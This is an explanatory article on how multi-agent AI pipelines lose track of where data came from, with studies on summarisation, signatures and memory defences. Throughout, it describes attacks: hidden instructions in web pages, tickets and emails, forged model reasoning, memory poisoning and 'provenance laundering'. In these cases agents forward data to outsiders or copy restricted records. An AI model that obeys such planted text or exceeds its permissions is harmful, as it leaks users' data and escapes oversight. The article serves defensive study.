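# Loss of data provenance in multi-agent AI pipelines

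## What is loss of data provenance, and how does it differ from prompt injection?

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it along the way. An AI system loses provenance when it keeps the data but loses this record. The failure mostly concerns systems built from agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call tools such as a web browser or an email client, and act on the results. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents pass work and text to one another to finish one task, and any handover can pass on the text without its record. A later agent may then act on a stranger's words as if the user had written them, or show a restricted document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

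Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* divides provenance into the data's origin, the transformations it went through, the decisions that drew on it, and its quality and classification. A security check usually needs only a label, which is machine-readable metadata attached to the data that records how far to trust it and who may read it. The trust level matters for integrity, which means protecting data and actions from people who should have no influence on them, and the read permissions matter for confidentiality, which means protecting data from people who should not see it.

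### From a web page to an email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a venue for a workshop. A browsing agent opens a conference centre's website. Below the official text, a visitor has left a comment saying that guest lists now go to a new email address. The browsing agent writes a summary with the capacity, the price and the new address, and sends it to a planning agent, which picks the venue. When the session ends, a model summarises it in short notes for later tasks, a step called memory consolidation. One note gives the address for guest lists. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send the centre the guest list. An email agent finds the note and sends eighty names and phone numbers to whoever wrote the comment.

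| Step | What arrives | What is left of the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing agent | The full page, from the browser tool | The page's location, and the fact that the new address stood in a visitor's comment |
| Planning agent | A summary by the browsing agent | The name of the sending agent, perhaps the page's location, but no sign of the visitor |
| Memory | The session, rewritten as notes | A date, and the system itself as author |
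| Email agent | One sentence from memory | Nothing that separates it from a sentence the user dictated |

The email address in the example came through every step unchanged. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, defines provenance loss as the removal of information about source, contributor or derivation. It adds that later components may still read the same claim but can no longer tell whether it is data from the environment, a user's preference, a model's inference or an authorised policy. Inspecting the wording cannot recover that distinction. The memory step in the example is ordinary practice. According to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), many practical agents store compact notes written by a model and no raw record of the session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agent systems, argues that how far a memory item is trusted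 should depend on whether it came from a user, a tool, retrieved evidence or another agent.

A system that does keep labels needs a rule for mixtures, because the summary draws on both the centre's official text and the comment. The cautious rule is that combined data is only as trusted as its least trusted source. If T(x) is the trust level of an input x, then an output y made from x₁ to xₙ gets T(y) = min(T(x₁), …, T(xₙ)). The summary is therefore untrusted, and so are the note and the recipient's address taken from it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies this kind of rule with three trust levels, from untrusted through agent to trusted. Even a trusted tool's output remains untrusted if its inputs were untrusted. The label on new data depends on the channel by which it arrived, not on its wording, since an attacker controls the wording but not the channel.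 For secrecy, the rule takes the maximum instead, so combined data is as restricted as its most restricted source. The trust rule is crude because it marks down the room capacity, which came from the centre itself, along with the stranger's address.

When the email agent tries to send a message, an ordinary program outside the model can intercept the call to the email tool and look up the label on the recipient's address. If the address came from an untrusted source and the message contains personal data, the program blocks the call or asks the user. If the label is missing, the program can only follow a default. Treating unlabelled values as untrusted would block notes that the user did dictate, while treating them as trusted would let the guest list go to the stranger.

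### Microsoft's entry

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues that Microsoft published in April 2025, lists "Loss of data provenance" as one of ten existing security failures. Security failures compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures harm users or society. "Existing" failures already occur in other AI systems, but agents make them more likely or more damaging, whereas "novel" failures are unique to agents. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, compiled the taxonomy from its own testing, reviews with other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside practitioners.

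The entry describes an agentic system that uses data sources to inform its actions and passes the data between several agents or components before producing output. Along the way, the system may lose the data's provenance, "leading to subsequent data integrity or confidentiality issues". Agents raise the risk because they have access to more data and are more complex.

One sample scenario is a confidentiality failure. A system consults several sources to make a decision, and some of the data is classified above the level the user may directly access. Output controls are supposed to keep that data from the user, but they depend on metadata that is lost "during agent-to-agent communication". When the agent justifies its decision, it shows the user the classified data.

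No attacker is involved here, and the user does nothing improper. The output check fails only because it never receives the information it depends on. A neighbouring entry on incorrect permissions describes a similar leak, in which an agent that turns personnel files into task lists also hands over the raw files, but in that case someone has to craft a prompt to get them.

The entry has no separate scenario for integrity failures, in which untrusted content comes to be treated as trusted. The guest-list example could fill this gap. The whitepaper does describe a test in which a single email plants a lasting instruction in an assistant's memory, but it classifies this integrity attack as memory poisoning.

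The label "existing" is a little surprising, because the whitepaper's own example of a novel failure arises in communication between agents, which is also where the classified-data scenario goes wrong. Bryan and colleagues don't explain the label, but presumably they had in mind that software lost track of its sources long before agents existed. To mitigate the problem, the whitepaper recommends giving each agent a unique identity, which provides an audit trail of who did what, and setting trust boundaries between kinds of memory so that a system does not blindly trust what it has stored. None of its seven areas of mitigation covers keeping metadata attached to data as the data moves. The entry includes no measured rate and no incident, so it is best read as a well-described possibility.

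"Provenance" also has a looser, user-facing sense than Microsoft's. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counts "unclear provenance" in 224 of 695 incidents, meaning that people could not tell where an output came from or whether a human had checked it. In one case, Amazon created listings for independent retailers by scraping their websites without their knowledge. This misled shoppers about who vouched for the listings, which can happen even if the company's internal records are complete. The figure is therefore little evidence of how often pipelines lose their provenance labels.

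### Why prompt injection is a separate failure

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could plant text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line" between data and instructions. They also mentioned that an injection copied into memory could persist across sessions or reach other applications that share the memory.

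Microsoft calls the attack cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. According to the 2025 whitepaper, an agent may act on instructions in any source it ingests, "regardless of its provenance". This differs from loss of data provenance because the model may follow an outsider's instruction even when the record of its origin is complete and correct.

A language model receives one stream of text, in which tags mark each passage as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect which of these roles it assigns to a passage. The training text was identical under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then wrapped a whole conversation in user tags. For passages written in the style of the model's reasoning,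 the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85 per cent that the role was reasoning, the same as under the correct tags.

They also asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on all but one model. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. The page arrived as tool output every time, so its provenance was intact. The models tested, including o4-mini and the GPT-5 family, date from 2025.

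Training can make models much more resistant to prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an open model against strong simulated attacks and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives tool-using agents ordinary tasks with and without injected instructions. With 800 tries allowed per task, the attack success rate was 8.8 per cent, against 78.8 per cent for the best earlier defence of this kind. Chen and colleagues define prompt injection as a problem in which the agent is told which parts of its input are trusted, and they exclude cases where the trust label is unknown. Their software puts the user's prompt in one type of message and untrusted data in another, and the model learns to obey only the first. This defence therefore depends on provenance, even though injection can happen without provenance loss. The guest-list note, for example, reaches the email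 agent from the assistant's own memory. If the surrounding software files that note with the trusted material, the training gives no protection against it.

Checks are placed outside the model because the model can't guarantee that it will keep instructions separate from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), stated that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between the two inside a prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard boundary. A program outside the model can tell web page text from user text, provided the pipeline has kept the label recording where each came from.

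Each failure can therefore occur alone. If an agent reads a poisoned page and immediately obeys it, that is an injection, but the record of where the text came from is intact. In Microsoft's classified-data scenario, provenance is lost without any injection. The guest-list comment also contains no instructions, only an address. *SPA* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, classifies such cases as prompt injection in a broad sense but notes that they require no explicit malicious instruction. An agent can carry out exactly the steps the user wanted and still pay into an attacker's bank account. A filter that looks for commands will find none in such cases. An honest visitor with outdated information would have caused the same leak as the guest-list comment, and *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that unsupported claims change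 as they move through pipelines even when no attacker is involved.

Prompt injection and loss of provenance do the most harm together. Suppose the comment now contains a hidden instruction to record that the user wants copies of all event emails sent to the new address. The injection succeeds when the browsing agent obeys and writes this into its summary. The planning agent receives it as a user preference reported by another agent in its own system, and memory stores the preference without recording that an agent reported it. Weeks later, the email agent follows what appears to be the user's standing preference, in a session that contains no web page or suspicious command. An intact provenance label would have let the program guarding the email tool detect that this "preference" came from a website, although it would not have stopped the browsing agent from obeying the comment.

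Forged provenance is closely related to lost provenance. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a model mistakes part of an untrusted text for trusted metadata, such as the name of a comment's author. The tool has recorded the true author, but the model misreads the record. Defences that kept the success rate of ordinary injected instructions below 1 per cent let through up to half of these attacks. A provenance label therefore has to be kept where the text it describes cannot imitate it.

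### What version 2.0 adds

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of red-team work on deployed systems. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announces seven new categories and does not mention the 2025 entry on data provenance. Two of the new categories are closely related to that entry.

Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent claims a false identity, or more permissions than it has, and the agent assigning the work does not verify the claim. Microsoft's remedy is to have every message between agents carry a verifiable identity, established by cryptography in high-risk settings, and to grant no extra permissions based only on an agent's claim. This establishes who sent a message, but not where its contents came from. The browsing agent could truthfully sign its summary, and the address in it would still be the stranger's.

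Session context contamination is closer to the integrity half of the old entry. An adversary introduces data early in a long session, and the data biases the agent's later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any single step. Microsoft reports that the technique was highly effective in its tests and hard to detect because no single step looks abnormal, but the post gives no success rates. The countermeasures it lists include "context provenance tracking", a structured separation of trusted system text from untrusted retrieved content, and limits on how much outside material a session may absorb. The post does not describe how such tracking would work, or how a label would survive when one agent summarises a page for another.

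## How is the origin of data lost when agents pass text to each other?

When an agent finishes its part of a task, it usually writes a new text for the next agent instead of forwarding what it read. A sentence in that text is linked to the web page, email or database entry behind it only if the model mentions the source or the surrounding software attaches a record. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), an experiment with agents that handle bank cases, uses prompts that tell the coordinating agent that its subagents report in writing and that "you see only that report, not what it saw or did". *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with one 32-billion-parameter model, the loss of facts relevant to the bank's policy rose from 0 per cent with a single agent to 85 per cent with a coordinator and subagents.

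Software can easily attach a record to a whole message, such as a list of every page the browsing agent opened for a summary. But it can't determine which page a given sentence came from, because the model combined the pages' contents. Tracing individual sentences requires either that the model report its sources correctly or that the summary later be compared with the originals. The same is true of recording whether any evidence supports a claim and who may see it.

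### What summaries leave out

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured how well restrictions on information survive summarisation when nobody is attacking the system. They wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which a conversation contains facts that the next agent needs and restrictions such as "for the coordinator only". One model summarised each conversation, and another graded how much of each fact and restriction survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (verbatim). In GPT-5-mini's baseline summaries, facts scored 0.99 and restrictions 0.95. With a limit of 25 words, facts stayed near 1, but restrictions fell to 0.69. Under the same limit, restrictions scored only 0.53 in a larger flagship model's summaries.

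When a sensitive fact reached the next agent without its restriction, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in 48 of 48 outputs. With an explicit restriction it did so in 2, but with the vaguer "use discretion" it still did so in 44. These tests resemble Microsoft's classified-data scenario, but they also measure how often disclosure happens. Wang and colleagues also tried a separate field listing who may see each fact, which cut disclosures to zero on both of their main models. However, they had filled in the field from the known right answers, and the method depends on those entries being correct. When they inverted the entries, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 cases.

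A restriction can also stay in the text but no longer be treated as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a reviewing agent had correctly noticed that an approval was missing. After several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2 per cent of the handoffs no longer treated the missing approval as a reason to stop, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of cases. In a separate test on a set of damaged handoffs, restoring the full description of the missing approval cut forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to zero. Prompting the agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the handoffs, cut them to 1.6 per cent, so a safe outcome is weak evidence that the information survived.

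Much of the information about where data came from is lost when agents summarise summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents work out the hidden rules of 56 small text worlds. In one arrangement, eight agents played in turn, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models, including gpt-6.1-sol, learned less this way than a single agent that kept its whole history. Liu then let the writer of each note consult the full record of earlier games, with the same 300-character limit. On the worlds with the largest losses, this recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss. The notes concerned rules, not sources, but a source should disappear in the same way, because once one summary omits it, the writer of the next never sees it.

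### An unsupported claim passes through five agents

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (November 2026), Cao and Dou followed individual claims down a chain of five agents. They used claims that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes, taken from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. Each agent received the previous agent's output and, without any new evidence to check it against, wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next.

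Cao and Dou used five open-weight models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They ran a same-model chain for each, with that model in all five places, and a mixed chain of Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, always in that order. In the text-only condition, an agent received only the previous text. In the other condition, it also received a structured record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the record with its output.

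Cao and Dou compared each output with the original claim using a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. They counted an output as equivalent if the probability of entailment was at least 0.30 in both directions and the probability of contradiction was below 0.65. They chose these thresholds by testing them against 145 outputs with human-reviewed labels. The table gives percentages of outputs, with the same-model figures pooled over the five models.

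| Stage | Same model: equivalent, text only | Same model: equivalent, with record | Same model: record kept | Mixed: equivalent, text only | Mixed: equivalent, with record | Mixed: record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.73 | 98.07 | 90.51 | 93.53 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 68.91 | 97.25 | 84.32 | 90.33 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 3 | 65.84 | 97.13 | 91.92 | 79.27 | 100.00 | 99.67 |
| 4 | 63.99 | 96.97 | 93.57 | 41.60 | 95.80 | 64.60 |
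| 5 | 62.67 | 96.95 | 91.45 | 31.33 | 95.73 | 99.93 |

With text only, most of the distortion in the same-model chains occurred in the first summary. The mixed chain preserved the original claim well until stage four, which Mistral handled. By stage five, 20.67 per cent of the chain's outputs contradicted the claim and 28.93 per cent had added something to it. The order of the models never changed, so the results can't separate the effect of Mistral's own tendencies from the effects of its position and the text it received.

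Even when an output counted as equivalent and the claim arrived intact, the agent reading the supposedly verified summary had no record that the evidence was missing.

On average, unsupported additions made up 59 per cent of the factual statements in a final output of the text-only mixed chain, and about 3 per cent when the chain used the structured record. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately, so it isn't clear which part caused the reduction. The format may explain much of it, since a model that has to return a claim in a separate field may simply copy it.

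The models were less reliable at keeping the record itself. An output passed only if it had the right structure and returned the same support status, source and evidence, with a correct history. In the same-model chains, between 84 and 94 per cent of outputs passed at each stage, but in the mixed chain only 64.60 per cent of Mistral's did. The test compared each output with the record the agent had just received, so an agent could pass by copying a damaged record. Granite's pass rate of 99.93 per cent straight after Mistral therefore doesn't mean that the lost information was restored.

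Cao and Dou did not measure how many records survived all five stages unbroken. Nor would an existing benchmark fill the gap, since *From Agent Traces to Trust* found none in its catalogue that evaluates a complete provenance chain. Multiplying the stage rates gives a rough idea, if failures at different stages are independent:

Same model: 0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145 ≈ 0.60

Mixed: 1.0000 × 1.0000 × 0.9967 × 0.6460 × 0.9993 ≈ 0.64

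The 60 and 64 per cent figures are illustrative, not measured. Unbroken survival in the same-model chains could range from about 52 per cent, if no claim failed twice, to 84 per cent, if the same claims failed repeatedly. The figure for the mixed chains hardly depends on this assumption, because almost all their failures happened at one stage.

Larger models would presumably copy such a record more reliably, but copying doesn't require a language model. Ordinary software could keep the source and history outside the model and reattach them to its output. This works as long as each message holds a single claim, as it did here. If an agent merges several claims into one paragraph, the software has to determine which record belongs to which sentence.

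### Why a signature doesn't establish origin

Cao and Dou's experiment had no attacker. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, listed 14 routes by which an outsider could attack a multi-agent pipeline. Three run through the user's input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. Their test system used six agents to analyse financial documents. They tried 50 attack texts per route on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). The highest success rate among the three models was 43 per cent for attacks through tool results and 31 per cent for attacks through messages between agents.

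One of Paul and Nandy's four defences gives each message a cryptographic signature and a provenance record, which names the agent that wrote the message, the task and the earlier contributors. Agents quarantine unsigned messages. Paul and Nandy report that this cut the success rate of attacks through messages to 2.8 per cent. Attacks through tool results still succeeded 43 per cent of the time, which makes sense because a poisoned document influences the agent before it signs its message.

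Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Four routes with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, but 2.8 per cent of 200 is 5.6, which is not a whole number. With all four defences, the paper reports an overall success rate of 4.2 per cent, but its figures for the four groups of routes imply about 3.2 per cent. The attack texts were also easier to stop than they might have been, because Paul and Nandy refined them to get past the agents' ordinary instructions, not the new defences.

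Another, more basic difficulty is that when a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which is one of the message routes, the system will sign the message as usual. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature, but the compromised agent does not need to forge one.

To sign a message, software computes a short code from the exact text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. The check doesn't show where the signer got the content, so the stranger's address in the guest-list example would pass. A list of earlier contributors wouldn't help if it named only agents, because the visitor who left the comment isn't an agent.

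Chen and colleagues measured this limit. In their system, an orchestrator turns a user's request into a list of requirements, each with a word-for-word quotation. Ordinary code signs the list, other agents work out a decision, and the code checks that decision against the list. When an attacker altered an unsigned list on its way to the other agents, Qwen3-8B committed to a decision that violated the user's requirements in 79.2 per cent of runs. With a signed list, the system stopped instead, so it never committed to such a decision but also completed no task correctly.

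The researchers then added one hostile line to the request before the orchestrator read it. With signed lists, violations rose from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1 to 63.9 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent for gemma-4-12b. In all of these violations, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. The quotations offered no protection because the code could confirm that the quoted words appeared in the request, but not that the user had written them.

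Chen and colleagues propose separating the user's own text from forwarded or retrieved content before extracting any requirements. Their prototype, which combines this separation with several other checks, blocked all the violations caused by the hostile line. However, it also refused 11.1 to 45.8 per cent of harmless requests, depending on the model. They had drawn its word lists partly from the attack texts.

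Requiring several signatures makes an attack harder. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the "authority cut" of an action as the smallest number of signers who can authorise it. If any two of three signers can approve a payment, the authority cut is two, so an attacker has to compromise two of them. This guarantee assumes that honest signers never endorse an unsupported false claim. Agents in a pipeline may not meet that condition, since two of them could read the same poisoned summary and both sign.

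Proof of identity can also make a model more trusting without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, when a false claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 was 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the action the claim was meant to justify. The increase was similar for true claims. The test combined proof of identity with a grant of authority, so it doesn't show how much identity alone contributed.

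*PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, assumes that an attacker fully controls the sending agent. A separate service logs the agent's tool results and signs the messages. The service distinguishes results the agent reported from results a gateway obtained by running the tool itself. A receiver could then check what the browsing tool returned without relying on the browsing agent, but it would still need a way to tell the visitor's comment from the conference centre's own text.

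### A case in ServiceNow's Now Assist

ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal company work, and Now Assist is its AI platform. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the platform's default settings let an attacker use one agent to recruit another. Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, had demonstrated the problem in a test.

Costello planted instructions in a ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read those of other users. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, that agent called a second one that could change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

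An ordinary prompt injection made the first agent follow the instruction. The damage grew because that agent passed the instruction to a second agent in the administrator's session, and Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the session. If the request had carried a label naming the ticket's author, a program could have checked that author's permissions and refused to open the restricted ticket. Microsoft recommends identity checks as a defense against inter-agent trust escalation, but they would have detected nothing wrong here because no agent had claimed a false identity.

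The detailed account comes from AppOmni, which sells a product for detecting such attacks. It describes a test, not a theft from a customer. CyberScoop also mentions the default settings, but relies on AppOmni's research. Still, AppOmni says ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, called it intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni advises customers to require human approval before agents use powerful tools, and to put agents with different tasks in separate teams. Either measure would limit the damage, but the second agent would still have no record of who wrote the instruction.

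## How does memory turn untrusted content into trusted content?

A message between agents usually matters only until the task is finished, but an agent can retrieve a stored note months later, when nobody remembers which page or email it came from. The note also sits in the agent's own memory, alongside things the user actually said.

For Microsoft's April 2025 whitepaper, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on GPT-4o and let it decide what to remember. The first email it received contained an instruction, presented as a new office procedure, to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the instruction. The researchers then sent 30 ordinary emails, 10 of which concerned internal code and needed a reply. In 4 of those 10 cases, the assistant forwarded the correspondence to the outside address.

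In the other six cases, the assistant had replied without consulting its memory. When the researchers told it to search its memory before every reply, the attack's success rate rose to over 80 per cent. The attack therefore worked better when the assistant used its memory as intended. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. Ten emails are too few for a reliable rate, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But in June 2026, Microsoft reported that its red team had seen both prompt injection and memory poisoning "at high frequency" in a year of tests on deployed systems, often in combination, though the post gives no counts.

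Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot protects its memory. Classifiers remove suspected injections before anything is stored, another check compares explicit memory writes with the user's intent, and an audit log records each update. The post also sets out the principle that a memory should carry "clear metadata about where it came from", and a goal of tracing each memory from its source to its later effects.

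### How a web page becomes the user's own routine

In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, an agent reads a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow whenever someone sets up a monitor. The model that writes the agent's memories stores this as "user workflow memory", keeping the workflow's code and the trigger. When the user later asks for help with a monitor, the agent retrieves the note and resumes the workflow, which now looks like the user's established routine.

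The researchers use the term "provenance laundering" for rewriting that makes untrusted content look as if it came from a more trusted source. Filtering for typical injection phrases did not reduce the attack success rate in a test of 30 synthetic attacks with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 0.933 both with the filter and without any defence.

The paper also reports a laundering rate, the share of malicious cases in which the stored note presents outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. This rate can be much higher than the attack success rate. In 96 malicious scenarios based on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-3B writing the memories, 8 attacks succeeded (a rate of 0.083), but 95 memories gave outside content authority it should not have had (0.990). Measuring only attack success would have missed most of the laundering.

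When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories for the same scenarios, the laundering rate was 1.000 and the attack success rate rose to 0.490. The smaller model had also laundered nearly every note, but the agent acted on the larger model's notes far more often. Even then, the undefended agent completed only 1 of 24 legitimate tasks, so a low attack success rate in this setting may reflect an agent that seldom finished anything rather than one that resisted attack.

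The memory writers in these experiments were mostly small models from 2023 and 2024. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in each pair contain the same claim, such as the user's home city, but in one the user states it and in the other it comes from a source that cannot speak for the user, such as a third-party report returned by a tool. They combined seven models with seven memory-writing prompts, including five prompts adapted from existing memory products.

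In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes turned the outside claim into an unqualified fact, preference or rule. The other combination stored none of the outside claims. On average, the models made this error in 17.8 per cent of cases, and the rate was that low only because they left the claim out of memory in 74 per cent. When they stored it, they dropped the limits on its authority about two thirds of the time.

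Telling the model what to preserve about a claim lowers the failure rate. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something the model had to store, the rate under their simplest prompt rose from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent. It fell to 9.9 per cent when they also told the model to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed it.

### A gate between memory and action

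*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes a defence called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. A model still writes the notes, but it does not influence how much authority they carry.

Each memory is a record with six parts: the text, its source, its trust level, the history of how it was transformed, its risk labels, and a flag for content derived from outside. The model writes only the text. The surrounding platform fills in the fields that determine authority, based on the channel the information came through and the platform's own log of user confirmations. Including the words "confirmed by the user" in a note therefore does not give it more authority.

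The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

The least-trusted-source rule from the guest-list example applies separately to each claim in a note that matters for an action, so a user's preference doesn't have to lose authority because the same note mentions a web page. A stranger's page still counts as external even when a trusted browser tool fetches it. Only a confirmation recorded by the platform can raise a claim's authority, and only for the same user, target and type of action.

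Before the agent acts, an ordinary program compares the claim's authority with the risk of the action.

| Proposed action | Minimum authority |
|---|---|
| Search, retrieve or inspect | External |
| Open a saved workflow or navigate to an account | User history |
| Send, post or delete something | User-confirmed |
| Buy or book something | User-confirmed |
| Change a password or other secret | User-confirmed |

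Suppose the web page had recommended a seller, and the memory now reads "The user orders monitors from Northgate". The user asks for two monitors from the usual place, and the agent proposes a purchase from Northgate. The gate classifies the call as a purchase, which requires user-confirmed authority. It then looks for the memory that supplied the seller's name. If the call names a memory, the gate uses that one. Otherwise, it compares the seller in the call with the stored metadata.

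It finds the Northgate note, whose source is a web page. The memory also contains a confirmed order for a keyboard from another shop, but that confirmation doesn't cover Northgate. The purchase requires user-confirmed authority and the note has only external authority, which is lower, so the gate refuses the purchase or asks the user. If the user approves it, the platform records the approval and the purchase can go ahead. External authority would have been enough if the agent were only looking up Northgate's prices.

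When the gate can't tell which memory supports an action, it uses the trust level of the least trusted memory the agent retrieved. This is safe, but it can block legitimate work.

### Why the firewall stopped every attack

With correct labels, no unauthorised high-risk action got past the firewall in any of the tests. When the researchers tested source notes in the memory text without the firewall's gate, the notes gave little protection. With Llama3-8B writing the memories, all 30 synthetic attacks still succeeded. With Qwen2.5-3B on the AgentDojo scenarios, the attack success rate was higher with source notes (0.219) than without them (0.083).

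Without reliable provenance, the gate stopped every synthetic attack but also blocked all 12 legitimate actions, because it couldn't find the confirmations they needed. A third variant replaced the gate with a text filter that looked for the preserved source notes, and it did as well as the full firewall in all four settings of that comparison. The experiments support keeping provenance and having something outside the model check it, but they don't establish that this particular gate is necessary. The gate should still be harder to fool than the filter, because an attacker can imitate a source note more easily than a platform record.

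Zhan and colleagues also found that models put too little weight on sources named in a note. They gave seven models a ready-made memory and a task that depended on it. When the memory omitted its source, the models took the prohibited action in 50.3 per cent of cases and the equivalent permitted action in 49.4 per cent, so they did not distinguish between the two. Naming the source in the text reduced prohibited actions only to 40.5 per cent. A separate, correct authority label reduced them to 5.8 per cent, or 2.7 per cent when the text also named the source, and permitted actions rose slightly to 53.9 per cent.

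However, the models themselves had to read and obey these labels. GPT-5.4 mini still took the prohibited action in 33.1 per cent of cases when the label was its only clue to the source.

The firewall's perfect score follows from how the tests were set up. In every malicious test, the platform had labelled the memory as external and recorded no confirmation, while every action that counted as a successful attack required one, so the firewall had to refuse. The legitimate high-risk actions came with recorded confirmations, so it had to allow them once it had retrieved the right memory. The largest test, with 3,680 web pages, followed the same pattern. These results mainly show that the software applies its rule correctly. The rule is still valuable because no wording, however persuasive, can change the outcome, but its protection depends on the labels being correct.

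The researchers damaged the labels in 726 scenarios taken from recorded AgentDojo runs, 629 of them malicious and 97 legitimate.

| Fault in the labels | Attack success | Legitimate success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10% of provenance missing | 0 | 0.887 |
| 20% of provenance missing | 0 | 0.814 |
| 10% of sources relabelled as user history | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 0.088 | 1.000 |
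| 10% of risk labels lowered to read-only | 0.112 | 1.000 |

Missing labels inconvenience the user because the gate treats an unknown source as the least trusted. False labels let attacks through, at a rate close to the share of labels falsified. However, relabelling outside content as user history did no harm, because a purchase or email requires a higher trust level than user history. Although the gate has six trust levels, its decisions on the dangerous actions in these tests in effect depended only on whether the platform had recorded a confirmation.

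That makes the confirmation screen an obvious target. The paper excludes attacks that trick the user into giving a real confirmation, but Microsoft's red team found that bypassing human approval was the most consistently exploited failure. One method was to wear users down with requests.

Some of the other test sets were very small. One, a web sandbox that counted only real changes on a server, had 20 malicious and 5 legitimate cases. All the experiments used a single agent, and the researchers leave shared memory and the transfer of authority between agents to future work. The firewall therefore remains untested in a pipeline where one agent writes the memory and another acts on it.

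A real system also has to determine which source supports each memory. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message behind each memory, then used ordinary code to look up its sender. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7 per cent of 4,453 memories. In an end-to-end test from conversation to action, using the labels reduced prohibited actions from 59 of 350 to none, while permitted actions barely changed, from 139 to 140. This is encouraging, but the outside claims in the benchmark were plain statements, not text designed to mislead the labelling model.

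### Tracing a memory's ancestors

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which earlier memories each new memory came from. The writer of an entry signs it cryptographically, and the system adds it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry also lists its "parents", the entries in the model's context when the model wrote it. Each link to a parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly that parent influenced the new entry.

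MemLineage numbers its trust levels from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. A new entry c takes the highest number among its parents p whose link weight w exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

If a web page strongly influenced a summary, and the summary strongly influenced a later note, the note inherits the page's external label. A gate then blocks sensitive actions that rely on the note, but the agent can still use the note to answer questions.

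Ouyang and Hou first ran three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer had added the poisoned entries, because in the other two the agent had signed the harmful memory itself. Full MemLineage stopped all three. Each result comes from a single fixed run, so the results show that the mechanism can work but don't measure how often it does.

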